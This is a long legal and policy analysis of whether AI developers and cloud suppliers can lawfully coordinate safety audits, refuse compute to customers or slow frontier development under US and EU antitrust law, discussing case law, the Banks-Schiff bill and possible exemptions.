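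The U.S. Supreme Court decided that this was enough to break the law. The FTC didn't have to measure the dentists' market power in detail, because it had found an actual effect in those towns. It also didn't have to prove that patients had paid more, because competing dentists had agreed not to provide a service their customers wanted.

A customer of the three cloud companies could say much the same, because it wants to rent 10,000 chips without an audit and the members have agreed not to offer that. If the members are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have 61% of the cloud market, a refused customer may struggle to find that many chips elsewhere. The Guild's members had a similar share, with more than 60% of dress sales in the higher of its two price ranges. If the members are SpaceX/xAI, CoreWeave and Anthropic, which have 7% of the cloud market, most customers could switch to another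 supplier at little extra cost.

The better a safety group keeps compute from customers who fail the audit, the easier it is for those customers to prove harm.

### Does safety count as a reason?

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the most direct safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics rule against competitive bidding barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for customers, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was bad for them. The society could at most ask for permission to write a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

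The dentists made a medical version of the argument, saying that insurers who relied on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The justices rejected this in principle and also noted that the dentists had no evidence that any patient had been harmed. The dentists' case was also weakened because one of the group's founders had told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money".

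Yet American courts often accept private safety standards, and a case about electrical wiring shows why. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the country's most influential electrical code. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic tubing for wires in buildings. Plastic was easier to bend and cheaper to install than steel, but there was some scientific concern that it could give off toxic fumes in a fire.

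Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest steel producer in this market, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the new members' fees and travel. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The association voted against plastic by 394 to 390.

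A jury found that Allied Tube had broken the law, even though it also found that the company genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic was unsafe. The company argued that it had only tried to influence a code that governments would adopt, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The Court observed that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. That was why most lower courts judged such standards under the rule of reason.

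The decisions are easier to reconcile if one looks at who makes the final choice. The engineers and dentists took a choice away from their customers. A fair electrical code gives builders and insurers information they would struggle to find themselves, and they still decide what to buy. The U.S. Supreme Court added in a footnote that companies face stricter scrutiny when they jointly enforce a standard than when they only agree on one, citing the dress guild and gas burner cases as examples.

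A federal appeals court applied a similar distinction in 1988. A company had sued the American Petroleum Institute for taking a long time to certify the company's pump rods for oil wells. The company lost because the institute only gave an opinion on the rods and didn't force anyone to buy certified ones.

An AI audit is harder to defend than an electrical code because it mainly protects people who never rent a chip. Builders generally want wiring that won't catch fire, while a cloud customer may see the audit only as an expense. The engineers had also appealed to public safety, so the cloud companies would need to show some benefit to competition as well. They could say that one shared audit saves customers from three separate ones, or that it helps careful customers prove they are careful. Both are reasonable arguments for a common audit, but weaker arguments for requiring all three companies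 to refuse everyone who fails it.

A court might reach a different result. Felstead thinks it could be more generous to AI developers because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall on people outside the transaction, but he doesn't think developers can count on this. In 1993 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of a financial aid agreement among leading universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the agreement had helped poorer students to attend. The Supreme Court has not accepted public safety as a defence in the same way.

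### Who can sue, and for what?

The Justice Department can ask a court to end an agreement, as it did with the engineers. It can also bring criminal charges, but it usually does so only for price-fixing and similar conduct. The FTC can order companies to stop, as it did with the dress guild and the dentists. State attorneys general can bring their own cases, and Felstead points out that federal decisions not to prosecute don't bind them.

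For most companies, private lawsuits are the bigger financial risk. A business that wins can recover three times its losses plus its legal costs. The plastic tubing company that sued Allied Tube won $3.8 million, tripled to $11.4 million.

Suppose the three cloud companies refuse a customer that would have paid them $40 million a month, and the customer spends $45 million a month elsewhere for a year. It has lost $60 million and could claim three times that, or $180 million. It could collect the whole amount from one of the three companies, and that company would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others pay their share.

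The seven outside suppliers would have less reason to sue, because they gain customers when the group refuses someone. One of them would have more reason to sue if the group kept it from joining and careful customers began to insist on an audited supplier.

### The European rules

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition by object or effect. A restriction "by object" is so plainly harmful that nobody has to prove its effects, which makes it roughly like a per se offence. But even such an agreement can in theory qualify for an exception under Article 101(3).

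To use the exception, the companies have to prove that the agreement improves production, distribution or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

EU competition law can apply to American suppliers because it can cover any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU, as Hua and Belfield (2021) note in *AI & Antitrust*. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and private claims can exceed the fine.

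A Belgian case shows how a joint condition with a real safety purpose can still break competition law. Belgian rules required washing machines and dishwashers to have a device to stop dirty water flowing back into the drinking supply. At first the water companies' association checked appliances against a list of requirements. In 1978 it agreed with manufacturers and official importers to use conformity labels instead. Those manufacturers and importers had about 90% of the market, according to Quimbee's *NV IAZ International Belgium and others v. Commission (ANSEAU)*, a study guide to the case.

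The labels disadvantaged independent traders, who bought the same machines more cheaply in other countries and resold them in Belgium. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 December 1981* (1981) found that these importers could not get their machines checked on the same terms as manufacturers and official importers. Identical dishwashers carried the same risk of polluting the water whichever company imported them. The European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's finding in 1983. It accepted that the agreement also served public health and reduced the cost of checks, but held that it still had the object of restricting competition.

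The Dutch crane case came closer to a no-undercut rule. A foundation called SCK certified companies that hired out mobile cranes. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 April 1994* (1994) focused on a clause that stopped these companies from hiring extra cranes from firms outside the scheme. A busy certified company would often need an extra crane for a day, so outside firms lost work because of the ban. Nine Dutch and two Belgian crane companies had complained in 1992, according to a court order on BAILII, a legal database.

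SCK argued that the ban kept cranes safe, but it lost in the Court of First Instance (*Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission*, 1997). The scheme did not accept equivalent guarantees from other certification systems, so a foreign company with safe cranes could still lose the work. Dutch law already set safety requirements for cranes, and the court thought that enforcing them was normally a job for public authorities, which nobody had assigned to SCK.

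Under this reasoning, the cloud companies would need to accept a customer's existing audit if it was as good as their own. Their position would also be weaker if the law already required audits and a regulator enforced them, although this is less of a problem while few such laws exist.

### When can a public purpose excuse a restriction?

European judges have sometimes decided that a rule with a public purpose doesn't break Article 101(1) at all. *Wouters* (2002) was about a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule reduced competition, because some clients wanted both services from one firm. The European Court of Justice accepted it because the bar could reasonably think the rule was necessary to keep lawyers independent and their clients' secrets safe. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court used the same approach for anti-doping rules, after two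 long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions.

*Wouters* looks much more favourable to a safety group than the American engineers' case, because it lets a court consider a goal other than competition. The restriction must still be necessary for that goal and go no further than it needs to.

In *Superleague* (2023), the Court held that *Wouters* does not apply to rules that restrict competition by object. Some of Europe's richest football clubs had planned a new competition, and the football bodies FIFA and UEFA threatened to punish clubs and players that took part. FIFA and UEFA ran their own competitions and could also approve or block new ones, but their rules had no clear, objective criteria for deciding. The Court held that these rules restricted competition by object, though FIFA and UEFA could still try to prove that the rules met the four conditions of Article 101(3).

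Google, Amazon and Microsoft might be in a similar position to UEFA. If they could refuse a developer under vague rules while competing with it, a court might find a restriction by object without considering *Wouters*. Clear criteria would give them a better chance, but it isn't certain that three private companies could rely on *Wouters*. Most of the successful cases involved professional or sports bodies that had some responsibility for regulating their field.

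The exception in Article 101(3) poses a different problem because it depends on the benefit to "consumers", which here means the product's customers, such as companies that rent chips. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission accepts that benefits to society can count, but only if the people who benefit largely overlap with those customers. Fewer AI accidents would help almost everyone, including companies that rent chips. But companies that rent 10,000 chips are a tiny part of the population, and they would pay for most of the audit. The group would have to show that the benefit to these companies made up for that cost.

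### The 2023 guidelines on standards

Under the same guidelines, an agreement between competitors on a standard will not normally restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone has access to it on fair terms. As an example of what to avoid, the guidelines describe a trade association that sets a standard and then pressures other companies not to sell products that don't meet it.

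The cloud companies could easily write an open audit standard that meets these conditions. A duty to refuse customers who fail the audit would break the condition that the standard be voluntary. Such a duty wouldn't automatically be illegal, but the companies would have to defend its effects on competition.

The guidelines are more lenient toward "sustainability" standards. Members can bind themselves to follow one if they leave outsiders free to ignore it and meet several other conditions. One is that the standard must not raise prices significantly if the members have more than 20% of any market it affects. The group with 7% of the cloud market would be under that limit if its share of the market for large AI rentals were similar. The group with 61% would have to show that the price increase wasn't significant. An audit that added $2 million a month to a $40 million rental would raise the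 price by 5%.

It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but they don't discuss AI audits.

### Is Project Glasswing an illegal boycott?

The legal scholar Madhavi Singh has applied American law to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. She sees a risk that the project breaks Section 1 because more than 40 powerful companies are working together and their competitors are left out.

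Singh's strongest example is Google, which can use the model to fix its browser before the model is available to everyone. A smaller browser company can't, so its product may look less secure later. CrowdStrike, a security company and partner, has the same advantage over smaller competitors that aren't partners. Singh also worries that the partners will share more than security information, and that their best practices will become industry standards that newcomers can't meet. She finds it unclear why OpenAI, Meta and Oracle weren't included.

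Singh doesn't fully trust the safety explanation either. OpenAI first held back GPT-2 because it might be too dangerous, but the large-scale harms OpenAI had warned about did not follow when it released the model. Singh wants the government to check whether Glasswing's restrictions are necessary.

The best reply is that Anthropic decided alone who could use its model. The Supreme Court recognised in 1919 that a company may generally choose its customers, and a single supplier's refusal isn't a group boycott. Anthropic signed agreements with Google and the other partners, but these were mainly between a supplier and its customers. In 1998 the Court limited the per se rule for boycotts to agreements among direct competitors, so the smaller browser company would have to show that Anthropic's contracts actually harmed competition.

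The partners are also free to compete, and the lessons Anthropic asked them to share with the rest of the industry should reduce their advantage.

But the reply depends on the facts staying that way. Google competes with Anthropic in AI models. If Google had asked Anthropic to exclude a rival browser company, or if the partners had voted on who else could join, Singh's boycott argument would be much stronger. Her worry about information sharing also still applies, because partners could break the law by discussing prices or product plans even if nobody was unfairly excluded. Both Section 2 of the Sherman Act and the EU's rules on dominant companies give a monopolist less freedom to refuse customers, though Anthropic would probably not count as a monopolist if competitors could offer similar models within months.

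The law would apply quite differently if several developers restricted access together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) discusses joint restrictions as a way to keep Chinese developers from copying new American models. One company's restriction may not help much if a competitor releases a similar model to everyone. But if the companies agree to restrict access, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output and apply the per se rule. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Companies face much less legal risk when each decides separately to restrict access than when they agree to do it.

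### The ten cloud suppliers in court

No court has decided a case quite like the ten-supplier example. Based on the cases above, the table shows how courts would probably rule on four versions of it. In all four, the three members require an audit of customers who want more than 10,000 chips.

| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 61% of the market, open audit, members may still sell to customers who fail | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
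| 7% of the market, open audit, members must refuse customers who fail | Probably lawful, because customers have other suppliers | Probably lawful, unless the aim is to exclude a rival |
| 61% of the market, open audit, members must refuse customers who fail | Uncertain, with a serious risk of losing | Uncertain; depends on whether the refusal is necessary |
| 61% of the market, members judge the audit in private and must refuse customers who fail | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

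The legal risk depends most on whether members may still sell to a customer who fails the audit. If they may, the audit mostly provides information. Amazon could refuse a customer over a bad report, while Microsoft could decide that the problem was minor and accept the same customer. The companies would have to actually decide separately, because a court could treat a secret understanding to refuse as an agreement.

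Market share matters most when members must refuse to supply someone. With 7% of the market, the three companies would have trouble hurting competition. In Europe, they would also be below the 10% combined share under which the European Commission usually treats an agreement between competitors as too small to matter. This threshold doesn't apply if the agreement restricts competition by object, which is how European authorities usually see a joint boycott meant to exclude a competitor. A court might also count only companies able to rent out 10,000 AI chips at once, and the three companies' share of that smaller market could be much higher than 7%.

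An open audit would help a large group defend its condition but might not be enough. Independent experts should write and apply the test, with published criteria and a way for customers to appeal. Members that also develop AI should have no vote on whether a competing developer passes, and should take the same audit themselves. These steps would answer the complaints about the gas association and the steel companies, but not the problem the engineers faced, because the members would still be refusing customers on the ground that competition for those customers is dangerous. In Europe, the steps would make it easier to argue that the rule is necessary and fair.

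Sharing customer data also carries a legal risk for the members, though a shared list of refused buyers isn't always illegal. In 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement companies to exchange information about customers' contracts because builders had been tricking them into supplying more cement than they were entitled to, and each company still made its own decisions about sales. In 2006 the European Court of Justice found that banks could generally share a register of borrowers' debts if the market wasn't highly concentrated, the register didn't reveal which bank had made each loan and all lenders could use it on equal terms. Three companies with 61% of the cloud market might fail the concentration test, and naming the company behind each refusal would also be a problem.

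An independent auditor could hold the list and tell members only whether a customer had passed, and why. Members don't need to know what a customer pays, how many chips it plans to buy next year or which other supplier it has approached. The milder no-undercut rule is difficult because it makes a company ask a competitor about a particular customer before making a sale. If the question went through the auditor, the company could learn about the safety problem without talking to its competitor.

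## Do suppliers need an antitrust exemption?

The three cloud companies in the ten-supplier example could lose an antitrust case if they hold most of the market and must all refuse a customer who fails their audit, even with an independent auditor and a fair appeals procedure. An exemption would protect them. A dispute over whether AI companies should get one began in September 2026, but it was mainly about agreements to slow their own work rather than conditions on buyers.

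### Amodei's request and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the dispute on 12 September with an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
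3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take the first step alone and promised to, but the second needs an agreement among competitors. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

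In an example from Holland & Knight, developers agree that a model able to break into software by itself must pass certain safety tests before its developer can improve or release it. Developers might also agree to limit how much compute they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems. The per se rule might cover these limits because they would apply to the developers themselves.

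Reports differ on how much protection the companies wanted. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk would not help a supplier group much if its members could not act on what they discussed.

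FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. According to NDTV Profit, he thought AI companies were asking for barriers against challengers, which sounded to him like "moat digging". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also saw no need for special treatment and argued that existing law could deal with dangerous products.

Other officials were more open to cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allowed companies to coordinate on safety and offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Mondaq quoted Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, as saying that legitimate safety work needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Kanter also said AI companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products.

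Chris Lehane of OpenAI likewise said that the three-company talks needed no waiver. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because competitors can lawfully discuss a dangerous flaw in their models but could break the law by agreeing to delay their next models.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and an order to stop. As Stan explains, the plaintiffs had no internal documents and relied on public statements and press reports. They argued that the request for a waiver showed that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one showed intent. The plaintiffs did not claim that the companies' safety concerns were fake.

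In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to slow or coordinate new releases. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned against letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, because the Supreme Court had arguably ruled this out in the engineers' case and companies could then ask for the same treatment for many other social goals.

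### Six legal routes

Most of the available legal routes would help suppliers exchange safety information. Fewer would protect an agreement to refuse the same buyers.

| Route | Sharing safety information | Refusing the same buyers | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks-Schiff bill | Yes | Perhaps, after notice to the Justice Department | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose |
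| Justice Department review letter | Yes, if the department agrees | Possible, but harder to get | No |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Yes, for technical threats | No | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes, within joint research | No | Partial |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes | Yes, if the government approves the plan | Yes, as a defence |
| Government rule | Yes, if the rule requires it | Yes, if the rule requires it | Yes, for what the rule requires |

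### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two exemptions.

The first lets companies exchange information or assistance about six kinds of AI risk. These include help with making biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft by China or three other countries. It does not permit boycotts, so the three cloud companies could warn one another that a customer had tried to steal a model but could not use this exemption to agree to stop serving that customer.

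The second exemption covers agreements to reduce the same risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Companies must first send the Justice Department a written notice that identifies the specific risk and describes the restriction, but they do not have to wait for approval. The sentence that rules out boycotts applies only to the first exemption.

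Several developers could therefore probably agree to give only vetted customers access to a model that is good at hacking. It is less clear whether the cloud companies could agree not to rent chips to a developer that failed the audit. Their refusal would limit that developer's training, and the bill does not say whose AI an agreement must limit, but a court might decide that Congress only meant to let developers hold back their own models. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), appears to treat all boycotts as unprotected.

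The companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. Google would find this hard to prove if it helped refuse compute to a developer that competes with Google DeepMind. A general audit of every large customer might be harder to defend than a restriction aimed at one danger, because the notice has to name a specific risk.

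If the companies proved their case, the refused customer could not recover its losses. The Justice Department could still stop the agreement by showing that it would probably increase AI risks overall. The customer might never see the notice, because the bill keeps it from the public.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier and narrower version proposed by Representative Bob Latta in June, protected exchanges of information to coordinate such limits but did not expressly protect the agreements themselves. It required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Either could withdraw the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill removed the FTC's role and this broader power to intervene.

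The exemption's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. NDTV Profit's unnamed source also said that lawmakers had added the Banks-Schiff bill to the defence bill. In early December, when congressional leaders were about to release the final text, it was still unclear whether the exemption had survived. The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

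Even if Congress passes the exemption, it will not change European law. Under Article 101, the three cloud companies would still have to defend a duty to refuse European customers.

### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department answers in a business review letter, which states its current intentions. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

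A review letter is more flexible than the laws written for sharing information, because a supplier group could submit its whole scheme for review, including the audit, the appeals procedure and the no-undercut rule. The department would probably be more willing to approve a shared audit that left each company free to choose its customers than one that required every company to refuse customers who failed.

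A favourable letter from the agencies would not stop a state attorney general, or a customer the suppliers refused to serve, from suing. Courts may still find the agencies' views persuasive, according to Mondaq.

Just Security argues that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. But the agencies can work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days, and in early April the Justice Department cleared a joint effort by medical distributors to get protective equipment to hospitals. A standing audit of cloud customers is less urgent, so the suppliers involved could wait a few months for an answer.

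### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement because lawyers had been warning companies not to share information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack, were unlikely to break antitrust law. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, customers or business plans.

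A similar statement for AI could reassure developers who want to share information about dangerous flaws, accidents or ways to block misuse. A list of refused customers would be harder to include because it names them. Mondaq also distinguishes technical warnings from discussions of release dates or the terms for offering models, which are closer to the decisions competitors should make independently.

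The statement could not prevent private or state lawsuits, and 20 months later Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The Banks-Schiff bill copies much of that law's approach.

### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research or make products together. Courts must judge their projects under the rule of reason. If the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. For the refused cloud customer that lost $60 million, this would reduce the largest possible award, before legal costs are added, from $180 million to $60 million.

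But the law would not cover the customer's case. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the law excludes agreements that restrict output and, with a few exceptions, agreements about how the members sell their products. The three companies could use it to develop a better audit together, but not to agree that nobody may rent chips without passing the audit.

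Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. An independent body that wrote the audit could therefore face less antitrust risk than the cloud companies that enforced it.

Felstead proposes amending the act to allow limits on output that reduce a demonstrated risk, with an expiry date and a public process for reviewing them. The change is meant for developers that pause their work after finding a dangerous ability. Congress would need to write the amendment more broadly to cover conditions that suppliers set for their customers.

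### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can cover a joint refusal. It lets the government bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A company that follows the agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust case.

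The government has to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the FTC, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let makers and distributors of medical supplies plan together how to get scarce goods to the places that needed them.

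An agreement for cloud companies could specify the audit and the conditions for refusing a customer, and create a way to appeal. This would protect outsiders more than the Banks-Schiff bill, which lets companies begin after sending a confidential notice. But the companies could not start the process without the support of the administration, which would have to accept that uncontrolled access to compute may threaten national defence.

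### When the government requires the condition

Suppliers least need an exemption when the law specifies what each of them must do. American export rules already do this for makers of high-bandwidth memory. A domestic law could similarly forbid each cloud company from renting more than 10,000 chips to a developer that has not passed an approved audit.

Such a law would also bind the seven outside suppliers. Amodei made a similar point about the pace of development. Quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulating all leading US companies the most effective method because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily.

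*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law in November. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Most of these duties would fall on developers. A cloud company could ask customers to show that they had met their duties, but three cloud companies that agreed not to serve customers who failed to show this could still face a boycott claim. To remove that risk, Congress would have to require cloud companies to refuse those customers.

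Encouragement from officials does not exempt suppliers from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that the government had known about and approved their joint scheme to support petrol prices. The White House accord of September 2026 would be an equally weak defence because, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, it is not legally enforceable.

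Congress has made more progress on rules for exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures to the defence bill, including the MATCH Act. These measures would restrict sales to China and make exported chips easier to trace, but they would not require an American developer to pass a safety audit before renting compute in the United States.

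### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000. One of their "safety zones" covered most groups with no more than 20% of each market their agreement affected. The cloud group with 7% of the market might have qualified, but the group with 61% would not have. The zone did not apply to agreements that courts condemn under the per se rule.

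The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines because they thought the text relied on outdated policies and had not kept up with the law. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption in 2026 does not mean he would oppose new guidance.

The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in 2026. Those who urged them to cover AI security included RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center. Felstead had suggested that new guidelines include safe harbours for AI safety research and confirm that the rule of reason would apply to good-faith work.

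No replacement appears to have followed. In September Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for that guidance in November.

New guidelines could help a supplier group even if they offered no safe harbour for refusing buyers. They could explain whether competitors may use the same auditor, how much the auditor may tell them about a customer, and what evidence would show that each company made its own decision. The proposals have mostly concerned research and security among developers. Felstead lists six kinds of useful collaboration, including testing one another's models and pausing development, but none of them is a condition on customers.

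### Does legal uncertainty stop useful cooperation?

The best direct evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. American companies say Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, often by hiding who they are. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so comparing information would help them all.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told lawmakers that its members had been very cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". He said distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If he is right, the companies' caution may have contributed to that loss, though nobody knows how much of the lead they could have kept by cooperating.

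The other evidence is weaker. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine how developers can work together on safety standards. A Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. But these companies would benefit from an exemption, and the article was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the Banks-Schiff bill. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries discourage cooperation.

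Companies have also cooperated without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may explain why the two companies used only models that were already public, but they could also have wanted to protect trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share safety information that same year, and the three-company talks began in 2026 without a waiver. No AI developer is publicly known to have asked for a business review letter, though asking would be an easy way to find out whether the legal danger is as serious as developers say.

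### The insurers who left

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance is a closer comparison for conditions on buyers. Eight large insurers founded it in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised that the greenhouse gas emissions linked to the insurance they sold would reach net zero by 2050. In January 2023 the alliance published rules for setting interim targets. An insurer could meet its target partly by changing the terms it offered heavy polluters or by selling them fewer policies, though the members had no common list of customers to refuse.

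Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, saying that insurers had very little room to pursue decarbonisation goals together without serious antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, suggesting that the alliance might be breaking antitrust law and demanding documents. Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and several others left within weeks.

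The alliance dropped its requirement to set targets in July 2023 and closed in April 2024. A new United Nations forum replaced it, and insurers can join without promising to meet a target. No court decided whether the alliance had broken the law.

Legal threats can therefore break up a group before anyone tests its agreement in court. But fear of antitrust law may not have been the only reason insurers left. Zurich said it wanted to focus on helping its own customers, and the attorneys general also opposed the alliance's climate policy. Some insurers may have welcomed a reason to leave because membership was increasingly causing them political and commercial problems.

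The insurers' experience also shows the risk of relying on federal guidance, because the threat to them came from the states, which a Justice Department letter would not have bound. An AI supplier group could face the same problem if a customer it refused had allies in a state government, or if voters there saw the audit as an attack on a local industry.

An exemption would give the group a stronger defence but would not keep it out of court. Under the Banks-Schiff bill, the four companies sued in September would still have to prove that they had acted for safety, and would have needed to notify the Justice Department first. They might win after years of legal costs and demands for internal documents.

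### Exemptions that outlive their reasons

Insurance also shows how long an exemption can last. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurers. Congress responded the next year by largely exempting state-regulated insurance, though it did not exempt boycotts. Congress did not remove most of this protection from health insurers until 2021, and other insurers still have it.

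One of the Chamber's experts warned that an exemption written into law might become obsolete as AI changed, while agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Companies may see that flexibility as a weakness, because the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines after 24 years without replacing them.

The Banks-Schiff bill has no expiry date. Congress could add one and require an independent review before each renewal, or copy the five-year limit on agreements under the Defense Production Act. A short limit would be especially useful for an exemption that lets suppliers refuse customers, because the number of cloud suppliers might fall from ten to four while the law stayed the same.

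Several critics think the exemption would mostly protect the companies that are already ahead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *The American Conservative* argues that slowing the frontier would help established developers at the expense of newcomers, who would find it harder to pay for compliance. Google's support for the Banks-Schiff bill will not reassure these critics, though smaller developers could use the exemption too.

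The danger to newcomers depends partly on what the companies are allowed to do together. A small competitor loses little if they share warnings about a security flaw, and it may gain if they share them with everyone. But if they can jointly refuse it compute, they can stop it from training a competing model. The Banks-Schiff bill is stricter about sharing warnings than about refusing compute, because its ban on boycotts covers the exchange of information but not agreements to limit the training or use of AI.

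## What would make a supplier group's rules legitimate?

Even if Congress gave the three cloud companies an antitrust exemption and their audit prevented some serious accidents, a developer in Kenya that needs 10,000 chips could still ask why it should have to obey the companies. It didn't choose them, and neither it nor the Kenyan government can remove them. If they hold most of the market and follow a strict no-undercut rule, it may have nowhere else to rent. Its signature on their contract would then be weak evidence of consent, because it would have had to accept whatever terms they set.

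The developer's complaint is about legitimacy, which is the right to set rules for others rather than the power to make them comply. The developer isn't claiming that the audit is illegal or useless. People also use the word "legitimacy" for a widespread belief that someone has this right. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish the two meanings in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). A supplier group could use advertising to convince the public that it has the right to set rules when it doesn't.

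Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and an imperfect institution can do a lot of good. Someone who accepts a rule-maker as legitimate has a reason to follow its rules even when they think a particular rule is poor. The Kenyan developer wants to know whether it has such a reason to follow the supplier group's rules.

### Participation and results

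The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws two arguments for obedience from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". The first, based on participation, is that people should obey decisions that come from their own preferences. The second, based on results, is that people should obey decisions that serve their common interest by solving problems they can't solve separately. The second argument also requires courts, individual rights and other limits that stop rulers from serving themselves.

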